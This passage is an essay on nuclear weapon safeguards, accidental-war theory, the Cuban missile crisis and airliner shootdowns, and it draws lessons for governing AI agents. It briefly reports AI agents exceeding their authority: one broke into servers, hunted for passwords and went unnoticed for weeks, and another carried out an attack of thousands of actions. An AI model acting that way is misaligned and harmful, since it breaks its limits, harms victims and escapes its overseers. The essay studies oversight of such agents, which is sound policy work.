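William Stevens spent some 30 years on these problems at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the weapons' electrical systems, and the National Security Archive (2022) obtained his history of the work. In 1954, Stevens writes, an engineer named Del Olson found that one of the new safety switches had faults that might delay production. A Sandia vice president told Olson that a delay was unacceptable, which Stevens took to mean that management would trade away some safety to stay on schedule. Olson's team fixed the switch in time anyway. The designers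 also disagreed about how many switches a bomb needed. Don Cotter wanted one in the low-voltage circuit and another in the high-voltage circuit, while Lee Hollingsworth, whose projects included the Mark 39 bomb, wanted only the low-voltage one. Neither persuaded the other, so both approaches went into the stockpile (National Security Archive, 2022).

On January 24, 1961, a B-52 carrying two four-megaton Mark 39 nuclear bombs broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina. The breakup pulled the safing pins out of one bomb, much as a crew would have done deliberately. The bomb's parachute opened, its battery came on, and it went through the normal arming sequence until it reached a switch that was still set to "safe." Sandia later concluded that only this switch "stood between the United States and a major catastrophe."

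The crew, the Air Force and the president all wanted the bomb not to explode, but by then their wishes could not affect whether it did. The decisions that mattered had been made in the 1950s, about how many switches to install, how much delay to accept and how many armed bombers to keep in the air.

### Always and never

In *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), the political scientist Peter Feaver described an "always/never" dilemma. Leaders want nuclear weapons always to work when they give the order and never to work otherwise, but a measure that helps with one aim often hurts the other. Sandia's engineers had made a similar point in a 1959 study, also released by the National Security Archive. They called safety "fundamentally a matter of playing percentages" and accepted that useful weapons could not be perfectly safe.

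The two-person rule, which the United States adopted in the late 1950s, requires two people to act together to fire a weapon, according to the reference article *Nuclear War, Prevention of Accidental*. Suppose one officer in a thousand would fire without orders and one in a hundred would fail to carry out a genuine order. If the weapon needs two officers who behave independently, the risk of unauthorized firing falls from one in a thousand to one in a million, but the risk that a genuine order fails roughly doubles, from 1 percent to 2 percent.

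More crews can reduce both risks. Each Air Force Minuteman missile squadron had five underground launch centers, each with a crew of two, and a launch normally required two of the centers. With the same invented numbers, the chance that two crews would launch without orders is about one in 100 billion, and the chance that fewer than two would obey a genuine order is under one in a million. The improvement disappears if one attack destroys all five centers, or if one convincing false order reaches them all.

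Two people who agree can still defeat a two-person rule. A permissive action link, or PAL, addresses this by locking the weapon until someone higher up sends its crew a code. President Kennedy ordered these locks in June 1962, in a memorandum that Interhack's *National Security Action Memorandum 160* transcribes under the title "Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO." As the title suggests, the original worry was weapons in Europe, and Bellovin (2004), in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, lists concern about America's allies as the first motive. He also quotes a supporting paper's prediction that the locks "would certainly deter unauthorized use by military forces." The locks provide deterrence by denial, since an officer without the code has little reason to try.

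The armed forces opposed the locks at first. They resented the suggestion that officers were untrustworthy and feared that a lock might fail in a war. According to Bellovin, the generals later accepted them because locked weapons could be kept closer to the front without the risk that Soviet troops would capture and use them. Some American weapons in Greece or Turkey still had no locks in 1974.

Some of the locks that did exist may have been useless. *How likely is a failure of nuclear deterrence* quotes Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the 1970s, who recalled that Strategic Air Command had set the codes to all zeros and that crews had to check before launch that no other digits had been dialed in. The Air Force told Congress in 2014 that it had never used such a code. If Blair was right, an inspector who only counted locks would have reported full compliance and missed the problem.

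The people who best understood the danger often had the least power over the weapons. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in his blog Restricted Data (2014), points out that Sandia's safety engineers were remote from the Air Force officers who handled the bombs, and that senior officers dismissed the engineers' warnings as civilian nonsense. Sandia made matters worse by calling some of its sensors "goofproofers," to which Air Force officers replied that they had no personnel who goofed off.

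In 1974 Sandia formally warned that seven types of air-delivered weapon needed repair or retirement. The National Security Archive describes the official response as mostly delay. One of the weapons that worried Sandia, a short-range missile carried on B-52 bombers, stayed on alert until 1990, when the defense secretary removed it from the planes after a senator and the Washington Post took an interest. Money worked better in the case of Richard Shay, an official who objected that the Navy had not done enough to stop a knowledgeable crew member from launching a Polaris missile. The Navy had to spend millions of dollars on changes, and Shay got a pay rise.

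### Should an accident be punished?

Schelling (1960) argued in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* that "accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." An accidental explosion leads to war only if some government decides to attack because of it, and that decision can still be influenced. He therefore treated accidental war as a problem of deterrence, though the deterrence has to work on frightened people who have only a few minutes to decide.

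His argument also explains why a promise to punish accidents would be dangerous. Suppose a Soviet missile is launched by mistake and hits an American base. Soviet leaders must guess whether the Americans are about to retaliate with everything they have. Suppose also that the Soviet Union would lose 80 in a war if it launched the rest of its missiles immediately, 100 if it waited and the Americans struck first, and nothing if it waited and no attack came. Waiting is better unless Soviet leaders think the chance of an American attack is above 80 percent. An American policy of massive retaliation for every launch, whatever the cause, would push that estimate toward certainty and give them a reason to launch the rest of their missiles.

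This is a failure of assurance. Leaders who have just had an accident need to believe they will survive if they don't attack. Schelling wanted both sides to have forces that could survive an attack, because a government that can still retaliate later doesn't have to decide within fifteen minutes. In the example, if striking first would reduce Soviet losses only from 100 to 98, Soviet leaders would wait unless they were 98 percent sure an attack was coming.

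Schelling thought that the wish for revenge should also be weaker after an accident, and that limiting the consequences should come first, "regardless of whose error it was." He accepted retaliation but wanted it limited, with the threat of more held in reserve. But limited retaliation works only if the other side recognizes it as limited. Gavin (2026), in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, quotes the Pentagon official Paul Nitze on Schelling's similar ideas for the Berlin crisis of 1961. Nitze said that if the Americans used three weapons, the Soviets might use six, and then the Americans would use twelve, until somebody decided to stop sending messages and strike first.

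Neither superpower seems ever to have publicly threatened to punish an accident as such, but neither promised to forgive one. Kennedy's 1962 warning about missiles launched from Cuba made no exception for a launch that Moscow hadn't ordered. An advantage of leaving the question open was that a government planning a deliberate attack could not count on passing it off as a mistake.

The closest thing to a threat against carelessness came later, in response to the risk of nuclear terrorism. In 2006 Robert Gallucci, a former American diplomat, proposed threatening to retaliate against any state whose nuclear material terrorists used in a bomb, even if it had only failed to guard the material. Michael Levi of the Council on Foreign Relations warned in 2008 that a government facing such a threat would be less willing to report a theft while there was still time to find the material. Heavy fines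 for break-ins at AI companies also discourage prompt reporting, but a delay in reporting a nuclear theft might lead to the destruction of a city.

### The hotline and the 1971 agreement

The United States and the Soviet Union instead agreed on ways to explain their actions to each other. In June 1963 they set up the hotline, a direct link between Washington and Moscow that carried written messages. According to a State Department account reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*, the United States used it during the 1967 Arab-Israeli war to keep the Soviets from misunderstanding the movements of its fleet in the Mediterranean.

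On September 30, 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement specifically about nuclear accidents. The U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* explains that even the most elaborate precautions could not rule out a disaster caused by a malfunction, human failure or an unauthorized act. The agreement imposes three main kinds of duty.

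- **Guarding against accidents.** Each side must maintain its safeguards against accidental or unauthorized use, and improve them "as it deems necessary."
- **Notification.** Each side must immediately report an accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that involves a possible detonation and could lead to nuclear war. The owner of the weapon must also try to destroy it or make it harmless. The sides must warn each other if their early-warning systems detect unidentified objects or suffer interference that could create such a risk, and give advance notice of missile launches that will leave their own territory in the other's direction.
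- **Avoiding misunderstanding.** In other unexplained nuclear incidents, each side must act in a way that makes its actions hard to misread, and either may ask the other for information.

The agreement has no penalties or inspectors, and each side judges for itself whether its safeguards are good enough. These gaps would seriously weaken a law for companies, because other people bear most of the harm when a company's safeguards fail. In 1971 both governments expected to be among the victims of an accidental war, so each already had a strong reason to take care, but they lacked a way to convince each other quickly that an incident was not a deliberate attack.

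An attacker could easily send a message saying "that was an accident." Schelling suggested having observers ready who could confirm during a crisis that neither side was preparing to strike. The duty to destroy a stray weapon also helps distinguish an accident from an attack, because a government that is attacking on purpose would not want to destroy its own weapon.

The United States offered its lock technology to the Soviets that year. Bellovin reports that they declined, preferring "people watching people who watched still other people." The Soviet system divided control among the military, the KGB and a political officer. Two governments could therefore meet the same duty of care in different ways.

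### Did the safeguards work?

Weaver notes in *One in a Million, Given the Accident* that no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident or without authorization, despite numerous accidents and close calls. That record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The Pentagon has listed 32 serious accidents with American nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. Even if each had carried a 9 percent chance of a nuclear detonation, there would have been about a 5 percent chance that none occurred. Since 1968, the American standard has been a chance of no more than one in a million per accident. Confirming that from experience alone would take about three million accidents without a nuclear detonation, so engineers have to rely on tests and models of the weapons instead. Madansky faced the same problem at RAND in 1958, when there had been no accidental nuclear detonations but nobody believed the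 risk was zero.

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan used the near misses to test two theories about organizations that handle dangerous technology. The sociologist Charles Perrow had argued that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems that have complicated interactions between their parts and leave little time to intervene. Todd La Porte and other researchers at Berkeley had studied organizations with remarkably few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, and credited backup systems, constant training and learning, and leaders who put safety first. American nuclear command should have been an easy case for the Berkeley view, because everyone involved understood the stakes. Sagan nevertheless found a long series of close calls that fitted Perrow's theory better.

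His most troubling finding was that safeguards can cause accidents. In January 1968 a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule, an American base in Greenland with a radar station for detecting Soviet missiles. The bomber was on patrol as a backup for the radar, so that if commanders lost contact with the station, the crew could see whether an attack had destroyed it. But a nuclear explosion in the crash could have destroyed the station too. Commanders would then have lost the radar and its backup at the same moment, as they expected to in a Soviet attack.

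Sagan also found that the military learned less from these events than it should have, partly because people hid mistakes or blamed subordinates to protect themselves. La Porte replied that the Berkeley researchers had never claimed that good organization makes accidents impossible. The two sides disagree less than their labels suggest, but Sagan's evidence should worry anyone who relies on an organization's own account of its safety.

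The historian Marc Trachtenberg doubted that the First World War, the standard example of a war nobody wanted, began by accident. He argued that the leaders of 1914 knew what they were risking and had not lost control of events to their military plans. In *The problem with accidental war*, Quackenbush (2023) likewise cites modern research that attributes the war to deliberate choices, and criticizes theories of deterrence for still depending on the idea of accidental war. The American think tank CNAS (2024) finds few conflicts that began without policymakers' authorization.

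Sagan's evidence is compatible with Trachtenberg's. Accidents with weapons happen often, but governments rarely go to war over them. That is encouraging for relations between states after an AI agent crosses a red line, though avoiding war would not undo the damage the agent had already done to a hospital or power station.

### India's missile in Pakistan

On March 9, 2022, an Indian BrahMos cruise missile flew into Pakistan. It came down roughly 125 kilometers inside the country and damaged a wall in a residential area, according to DW's *India fires officers for Pakistan missile mishap* (2022). No one was reported hurt. The BrahMos can carry a nuclear warhead, but this one was apparently unarmed.

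Pakistan's military announced the intrusion on March 10. India said nothing in public until March 11, when its defense ministry blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance and called the event "deeply regrettable" (DW, *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan*, 2022). Pakistan's foreign ministry asked why India had waited for Pakistan to speak first, why the missile had not destroyed itself, and whether India's armed forces or "some rogue elements" had been in charge of it.

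The two countries had a military hotline, a 2007 agreement to notify each other of accidents with nuclear weapons, and an agreement to announce ballistic missile tests. Neither agreement clearly covered a conventional cruise missile launched by mistake.

Pakistan did not retaliate. Bloomberg, citing unnamed people, reported that it had prepared to fire a similar missile but held back because something about the launch looked wrong. A single missile that did not explode, fired when the two countries were not in a crisis, was an unlikely way to start a war. Daily Times, a Pakistani newspaper, said that the two rivals handled the incident calmly because there were no casualties. Pakistan might have reacted very differently if the missile had hit an airliner or had arrived during the fighting of February 2019.

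Pakistan demanded a joint inquiry, arguing that India could not be left to investigate itself. India refused and held its own. In August it dismissed three air force officers, including a group captain and, according to ThePrint's *3 IAF officers sacked for accidental firing of BrahMos missile* (2022), a commanding officer of the missile unit. TRT World notes that India first described a malfunction, but its inquiry found that the three had departed from standard procedures. Pakistan rejected the result and repeated its demand for a joint inquiry.

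So the only punishment came from India, which owned the missile. Unlike Pakistan, India had the records, knew who had been on duty and could end their careers. A threat from Pakistan could at most have given India another reason to be strict.

India dismissed three officers over the launch, but the dismissals don't settle whether it punished the right people. One of the officers challenged his dismissal in court, arguing that the air force had trained him only for maintenance, not operations. The air force answered that the crew had left the missiles' combat connectors plugged in, which made the launch possible. If the training was at fault, dismissing the officers would not prevent another launch, and Pakistan had no way to find out whether it was.

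### Weapons that wait and agents that act

A BrahMos missile can't launch with its connectors unplugged. A nuclear bomb needs power, the right sequence of signals and usually a code to detonate, and its designers can add another condition without impairing any other function. An AI agent is useful because it acts on its own, often thousands of times in a single task, so every safeguard against red-line crossings also interferes with its ordinary work. The always/never dilemma, how to make a system always work when it should and never when it shouldn't, therefore arises every few seconds instead of once in a war.

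Nuclear engineers treat accidents and intruders as separate problems. Bellovin describes a safety device in modern weapons that blocks detonation until it receives a particular 24-bit signal, and locks itself after a single wrong bit. The signal is not secret, because the device guards against accidents such as fires and lightning strikes. A separate system, the permissive action link (PAL), keeps out unauthorized people. An AI agent that breaks into a server without orders combines the two problems. The intrusion is an accident for the government and the developer, but the agent searches for passwords and tries another way in when one fails, as an intruder would.

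The duty to notify depends on the owner knowing what has happened. Air forces notice missing missiles, and Pakistan tracked the BrahMos on radar, but OpenAI did not notice its agent's intrusion in Australia for weeks.

Developers can still copy the two-person rule by requiring a person to approve an agent's riskier actions. They would have to choose those actions carefully, because checking every action could take too long. At 30 seconds each, checking the roughly 17,600 actions in the Hugging Face attack would have taken about 147 hours, longer than the attack lasted.

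## The Cuban missile crisis and the threat that leaves something to chance

Locks on nuclear weapons and agreements about accidents make an unintended war less likely. Schelling noticed that a government can also use the danger of such a war as a threat. His idea is worth testing carefully against the case of AI agents, because it is the best-known attempt to explain how events that nobody chooses can still deter.

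### Schelling's slope

A government's threat to start a nuclear war over a limited dispute is hard to believe, because carrying it out would destroy the government too. The threat is usually even less believable if the government says that it *may* go to war rather than that it *will*. As Schelling (1980) explains in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, a government that says "may" admits that it can still choose, and its opponent can guess what it would prefer when the time comes.

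The exception is a threat whose last step the threatener does not fully control. Schelling's example was the chance of war through a false alarm, a mechanical failure or somebody's panic. Soviet aggression would raise tension, which would put both sides' forces on alert and make them more likely to start a war by mistake. Soviet leaders therefore had a reason to hold back even if they were certain that no American president would choose nuclear war.

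Schelling pictured the brink of war as a curved slope that gets steeper further down. People more often picture the edge of a cliff, where someone looks down and decides whether to jump. On Schelling's slope, two climbers are roped together, and either can frighten the other by moving to where he might slip despite his best efforts. Similarly, a passenger in a boat may persuade the others to row if he starts rocking it, but he won't persuade them by threatening to capsize it and drown everyone.

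The purest version of a threat that leaves something to chance is an imaginary box containing a roulette wheel. The wheel spins once a day, and each spin has a small, known chance of setting off total war. The owner can't switch it off, and it stops only when the other side has done what the owner demanded.

With such a box, a bigger threat can be worse because both countries bear the risk of war while the other side complies. If the wheel has a 1 in 500 chance of starting a war each day, and the other side needs ten days to comply, both countries run a risk of about 2 percent even if the other side decides to give in immediately. The threat remains credible if no war starts, just as someone who survives a round of Russian roulette has no reason to think the next round is safer.

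### A contest in bearing risk

Suppose a government is in a dispute where giving way would mean a loss of 10 and a nuclear war would mean a loss of 1,000. If it holds out at a risk *r* of war, its expected loss is 1,000 × *r*, which exceeds 10 when *r* is above 1 percent. The government should therefore give way if it expects to run a higher risk than that, even if war is still very unlikely.

The political scientist Robert Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, generalized this calculation. Let *w* be what a government gains by prevailing, *s* what it loses by submitting and *d* what it loses if the crisis ends in disaster. Running the risk is worthwhile as long as

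*w*(1 − *r*) − *dr* ≥ −*s*

The largest risk that satisfies this is the government's resolve:

*R* = (*w* + *s*) / (*w* + *d*)

When *w* is 0, *s* is 10 and *d* is 1,000, resolve is 1 percent. If *w*, the gain from prevailing, is 10 instead, resolve rises to about 2 percent.

In Powell's model, the risk grows for as long as a crisis lasts, and each government decides how long to hold out. He compares this to an auction in which the bids are amounts of risk. If one government would accept a risk of up to 3 percent and the other only 1 percent, the crisis ends when the risk reaches 1 percent, and the government that backs down has run the same risk as the one that prevails.

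A government that knows it will lose such an auction should therefore give way at the start, so there is no crisis when both sides know who is more resolute. Crises happen when each side thinks the other will probably quit first, and they are most dangerous when the balance of resolve is least clear. Even then, governments should stop well short of their limits. In one of Powell's examples, each side thinks there is an even chance that the other's resolve is 10 percent or less. A government whose own resolve is 10 percent then runs a risk of only about 1.5 percent, because bidding higher improves its chance of winning without guaranteeing it.

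### October 27, 1962

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy announced a naval blockade and demanded that the Soviets remove the missiles. The blockade could not remove the missiles already on the island, but it raised the chance that somebody would start shooting.

On October 27, a Soviet anti-aircraft missile brought down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. Two Soviet generals had given the order after failing to reach their commander. They expected an American attack and didn't want the plane to get home with its photographs, but their orders from Moscow let them fire only if the Americans attacked.

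The same day, another U-2, flying from Alaska to the North Pole to collect air samples, got lost and flew over Soviet territory. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and American fighters took off to protect it. The American fighters carried nuclear air-to-air missiles because that was standard procedure during a nuclear alert.

American warships in the Atlantic dropped small practice charges to try to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to the surface. Washington had told Moscow that it would signal to submarines in this way, but B-59 never received the message. The Americans did not know that the submarine had a nuclear torpedo. Vadim Orlov, a radio intelligence officer on board, said decades later that the exhausted captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have begun and ordered the torpedo made ready. By Orlov's account, other officers, including Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff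 of the submarine's brigade, calmed Savitsky down, and B-59 surfaced.

Kennedy and his advisers wrongly assumed that Moscow had ordered the shootdown. It came a day after a conciliatory letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and a few hours after a tougher public one, so it seemed to fit a hardening Soviet policy. Kennedy called it an escalation, and his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, admitted that he didn't know how to interpret it. Khrushchev wrote to Fidel Castro the next day as though the Cubans had fired the missile, which he either believed or pretended to believe.

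Khrushchev also asked Kennedy whether the flight over Soviet territory was a provocation, and pointed out that his forces could easily have mistaken the plane for a nuclear bomber. Kennedy replied that it was a navigational error, expressed regret and promised precautions. Neither leader knew at the time how close B-59 might have come to firing.

### Why Kennedy did not retaliate

Kennedy's advisers had agreed on October 23 that if the Soviets shot down a U-2, the United States would probably bomb the anti-aircraft site responsible. When a U-2 was shot down, Kennedy decided to wait. He wanted to give Khrushchev time to answer an offer to end the crisis, and according to his brother Robert's memoir, he worried less about the first step of escalation than about the fourth and fifth. He could drop the plan easily because it was private. If he had publicly promised to bomb the site, he would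 have had to back down publicly.

That evening Robert Kennedy met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. He offered a public promise not to invade Cuba and a secret one to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. According to Dobrynin's report to Moscow, Kennedy also warned that some generals were eager to fight and that the situation might get out of control. This warning was close to Schelling's threat, and the shootdown was evidence that the danger was real. On October 28 Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles.

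Historians still disagree about much of that Saturday. The story of B-59 depends on a few recollections from long afterwards. Arkhipov said the dangerous moment came after the submarine had surfaced, when American planes flew low over it and fired, and the captain thought they were attacking. Other Soviet submariners doubted that the captain meant to use the torpedo. It's also unclear what Kennedy would have done on Monday if Khrushchev had refused. Kennedy had told his advisers that the United States would hit back if the Soviets fired on more planes, but his secretary of state, Dean Rusk, disclosed in 1987 that Kennedy had also prepared a way to accept a public deal in which both sides withdrew missiles.

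The largest dispute is over why Khrushchev gave way. The historian Marc Trachtenberg, whom Powell quotes, found that leading American officials believed a nuclear war could start without anyone deliberately choosing it. They accepted some risk of this and deliberately used it to influence the Soviets. Trachtenberg doubted that this was brinkmanship, because he thought the theory required leaders who were eager to take risks. Powell answers that it only requires leaders who are more reluctant to back down than to take risks.

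But the Americans also had far more nuclear weapons and much stronger conventional forces near Cuba. Matthew Kroenig's *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013) examined 52 pairings of opponents in nuclear crises and found that the side with nuclear superiority was more likely to win. *Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that a government can coerce a nuclear-armed opponent by threatening a limited conventional success, provided it can achieve one without passing the level of escalation it wants to avoid. In *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015), Powell added military power to his earlier model, because using more force puts more pressure on an opponent but also raises the risk of a wider war. Fear of losing control probably hastened the settlement in 1962, but nobody can separate the effect of that fear from the effects of American strength and the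 secret offer on Turkey, because that Saturday is the only case of its kind.

### What leaders do with chance

*The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2023) also starts from Schelling's point that accidents lead to war only through decisions. Pauly and McDermott argue that theorists have neglected the people who make those decisions. They say that in Schelling's picture one climber slips and pulls the other into the abyss, whereas in a real crisis the climber who slips lands on a ledge, perhaps injured, and decides whether to climb back up or jump further.

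If leaders calculated coolly at that point, an accident would be much less frightening, because neither side would gain by turning it into a war. Pauly and McDermott think accidents frighten governments because leaders might be too humiliated, furious or vengeful to calculate coolly. Leaders also tend to overestimate their control over events, which makes them take risks they should avoid according to the model. They tend to see an opponent as more united and disciplined than it is, while expecting the opponent to notice the divisions on their own side. Kennedy's advisers made this mistake when they read the generals' shootdown as Khrushchev's policy.

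The criticism is partly unfair to Schelling, who included panic, madness and misread intentions in his own list of what might go wrong. It is more damaging to models like Powell's, where risk rises steadily with time and each government knows how much risk it has taken. On October 27, no one in the White House could have said whether the risk was closer to 1 percent or 30 percent.

Leaders have also struggled to fake a loss of control. In 1969 President Nixon wanted North Vietnam to think he was angry enough to do anything, and sent 18 bombers with nuclear weapons toward the Soviet Union. Two of them flew dangerously close to each other, so the risk of an accident was real. But a senior North Vietnamese diplomat later recalled that his side saw a calculating president whose leverage was shrinking as American troops went home. Pauly and McDermott add that the trick can fail even when the other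 side believes it, because a leader who really is out of control can't credibly promise to hold back if the other side complies.

### Handing the launch decision to a machine

A government could try to remove the leader's choice. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a partly automatic system, known as Perimeter or Dead Hand. If its sensors detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil and it had lost contact with the leadership, it would give officers in a protected bunker the authority to launch.

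In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested whether full automation would make a nuclear threat more believable. They asked people in Britain to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and threatened to use a nuclear weapon if NATO attacked Russian forces there with missiles or strike aircraft. In one version, Vladimir Putin kept control of the launch. In the other, an AI system would launch the weapon automatically once Russia's early-warning systems detected a NATO attack. In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

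| Sample | Believed chance that Russia would launch if NATO attacked | Support for attacking anyway | Believed chance of a launch by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, 2023 | 12.3 points higher with automation | Lower: 20% were strongly opposed, against 10.9% without automation | About 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, 2024, with milder wording | Higher | No statistically significant difference | Higher |
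| 117 members of Parliament, 2024 | About 39% in both versions | About 9 points lower | No significant difference |

Puzzlingly, automation made the politicians less willing to defy the threat but no more inclined to believe it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates when a machine was in charge, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters. An earlier draft of the study, *Out of the Loop* (2025), also found that the explicit threats were more credible and more effective than a vaguer one that did not mention nuclear weapons.

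The experiments probably overstate what automation would achieve, because the participants knew that the system was switched on. A real government would have to convince its enemies of that, and they would have good reason to suspect a bluff. Survey answers are also a weak guide to what ministers would do in a war.

If the American response to the loss of a U-2 on October 27 had been automatic, the two Soviet generals could have started a war that Khrushchev didn't want. Kennedy's ability to wait made his threats less certain, but it also kept an unauthorized act from setting off the punishment.

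### When the AI agent is the source of chance

In Schelling's examples, the target decides whether to misbehave, chance affects what happens next, and the danger falls when the target stops. With an unchosen AI crossing, chance affects whether the misbehavior happens, so the home government can't be sure whether an agent will cross the line. The deterring government can decide how to respond, but yielding reduces the danger only as far as the home government can control the agents.

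Schelling briefly considered a similar case, in which an opponent might be unable to stop its forces because they had gained too much momentum or were puppets or satellites it didn't fully control. He recommended threatening such an opponent with a risk of war instead of a certainty. If a government threatens a one-in-twenty chance of all-out war and fails to stop the aggression, it still has a nineteen-in-twenty chance of avoiding that war, and the threat "may deter anything that is still within his control."

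The control a government still has therefore matters more than the size of the threat. Suppose slowing AI development would cost the home government 10 a year, and every serious crossing would lead to a confrontation with a 5 percent chance of a war costing 1,000. Each crossing would then have an expected cost of 50. If slowing down would cut the yearly chance of a crossing from 40 percent to 10 percent, it would save the government an expected 15 a year, more than the 10 it would cost, so the government should slow down.

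If slowing down would reduce the chance of a crossing only to 38 percent, the saving is 1, so the home government does not slow down. Both countries then run a 2 percent risk of war every year without preventing any crossings. To make slowing down worthwhile, the deterring government would have to raise the chance of war after each crossing above 50 percent. Even if the home government then slowed down, the two countries would face at least a 19 percent chance of war every year.

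The home government may also be better placed to use Schelling's tactic than the government trying to deter it. The home government has the dangerous agents, and it could let them run while it presses other countries for concessions. Those countries would have a reason to give in, provided they believed the home government could still stop the agents.

Shared risk could still push a government to slow development, but only under fairly narrow conditions. Powell's model applies only if both sides fear some outcome more than giving way. The intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal was nowhere near that serious. An agent that disabled a power grid or got into a nuclear early-warning system might be serious enough. The home government also needs real authority over its developers and restrictions that work quickly. It can order a company to shut down its agents within hours, but it can't recall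 a model that has been publicly available to download.

When Khrushchev withdrew his missiles, the main danger ended for both sides, but a government that slows its own AI development is still exposed to crossings by everyone else's agents and may fall behind. It has much more reason to slow down if its rivals do the same and it can check that they have. Governments could also easily misjudge how much risk another government will accept, which adds to the danger. Betts, whom Powell cites, thought that the Cold War became calmer after the crises over Berlin and Cuba had shown how far each side would go, and governments have had no comparable experience with AI crossings.

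The idea works best for short restrictions during a crisis. On October 28, 1962, the Soviet defense minister, who had already told his commanders in Cuba that they had been hasty, grounded their fighters so that they wouldn't collide with American planes. He gave up little by doing so, and the order took effect at once. Two governments in a military confrontation would have a similar reason to take their most capable AI agents off the internet for a few weeks, because each might mistake an intrusion for the start of an attack.

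## Airliners shot down in error, from Iran Air 655 to MH17

Military crews have several times shot down an airliner after mistaking it for the start of an attack. These shootdowns are the longest record of how governments react when another country kills their citizens and says it didn't mean to. Unlike an AI agent's break-in, a shootdown involves a person who decides to fire. But in most of these cases that person thought the target was military, so a threat to punish whoever killed airline passengers would have seemed irrelevant.

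### Seven minutes aboard the Vincennes

On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The Airbus was on a scheduled flight to Dubai and was 27 minutes late. About seven minutes after the ship detected it, Captain Will Rogers decided to shoot it down. All 290 people on board died.

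Rogers believed he was firing at an Iranian F-14 fighter. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) traces the mistake to an operator who checked the plane's identification signal just after takeoff. He left his equipment pointed at the airport for almost 90 seconds while the plane flew away, and the equipment probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground. Another sailor then reported, more and more loudly, that the plane was descending toward the ship. It was climbing, and the ship's computers showed this the whole time. A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested that the sailor had unconsciously distorted the data to fit what he already believed, which they called "scenario fulfillment."

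*The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a Navy history, gives another possible source for the false report. The plane's tracking number had changed, and when Rogers asked about the old number, he got an accurate report on a different aircraft, an American jet descending toward its carrier. Aboard USS Sides, a nearby frigate, the crew saw the plane climbing. Their commander, David Carlson, concluded that it was an airliner but didn't pass this on because he assumed that the Vincennes's more advanced radar gave its crew a better picture.

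Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, found that Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds to decide and had acted prudently on what his crew told him. He recommended no discipline for anyone. General George Crist, the regional commander, issued a letter of censure to one officer, who had passed on the reports of a descent without looking at his screen. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought the officer had done nothing culpable. He also argued that such letters were meant to be private, and this one hardly could be after so much publicity. The defense secretary had the letter withdrawn. When Rogers left the ship the following year, he received the Legion of Merit, a high military decoration.

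Crowe mainly blamed Iran, for letting an airliner fly into a gunfight. But Cox reports that the Vincennes was in Iranian waters against standing orders, chasing gunboats that were not attacking merchant ships at the time. The Pentagon removed this from the first version of the investigation it released. Crowe had told reporters that the ship was in international waters, and later admitted that this was wrong. In ADST's *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014), a collection of diplomats' memories, one American official recalls speculation that the Navy was "probably not prudent enough before shooting," which the official couldn't say publicly.

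### Regret without liability

President Reagan's administration decided within nine days of the downing of Iran Air 655 to compensate the victims' families. It wanted to keep the money away from Iran's government and would pay nothing for the plane, because the state owned the airline. The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported precedents ranging from the $30,000 per victim that Israel paid after shooting down a Libyan airliner in 1973 to claims of up to $1 million per victim after an Iraqi attack on the American frigate Stark in 1987.

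Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice in May 1989. Two months later, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Offers Up to $250,000 for Each Death on Iran Jet* (1989), the United States offered $250,000 for each victim who had worked full-time and $100,000 for each of the others, if Iran named a suitable intermediary to distribute the money.

The court never ruled on who was at fault, because the two governments settled in February 1996 and the International Court of Justice (1996) removed the case from its list. Under the International Court of Justice's *Settlement Agreement*, the United States paid $131.8 million, of which $61.8 million was for the heirs of 248 Iranian victims. The agreement records America's "deep regret" but admits no legal liability, and states that the settlement is not a precedent. Briscoe's *U.S. Settles In Downing Of Iranian Jet* reports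 that families would get $300,000 for each wage earner killed and $150,000 for each other victim. The US government said the other $70 million settled unrelated banking claims. Iran's state news agency reported that $30 million was for the airliner, but American officials denied this.

American consumer prices rose by about a quarter between the offer and the settlement, so $250,000 in 1989 had the buying power of about $311,000 in 1996. After nearly seven years in court, a wage earner's family got slightly less than the original offer after inflation, while other families got somewhat more.

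### MH17: convictions that nobody can enforce

On July 17, 2014, a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, where Russian-backed separatists were fighting the Ukrainian army. All 298 people on board died, including 196 Dutch citizens and 38 Australians. That afternoon, someone boasted on a social media page linked to Igor Girkin, a separatist commander, that the separatists had shot down an An-26, a Ukrainian military transport. The post soon disappeared. The missile's crew probably also mistook the airliner for a military transport, but nobody has publicly established who they were.

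Russia has never admitted any involvement. It has blamed a Ukrainian fighter jet and, later, a Ukrainian missile.

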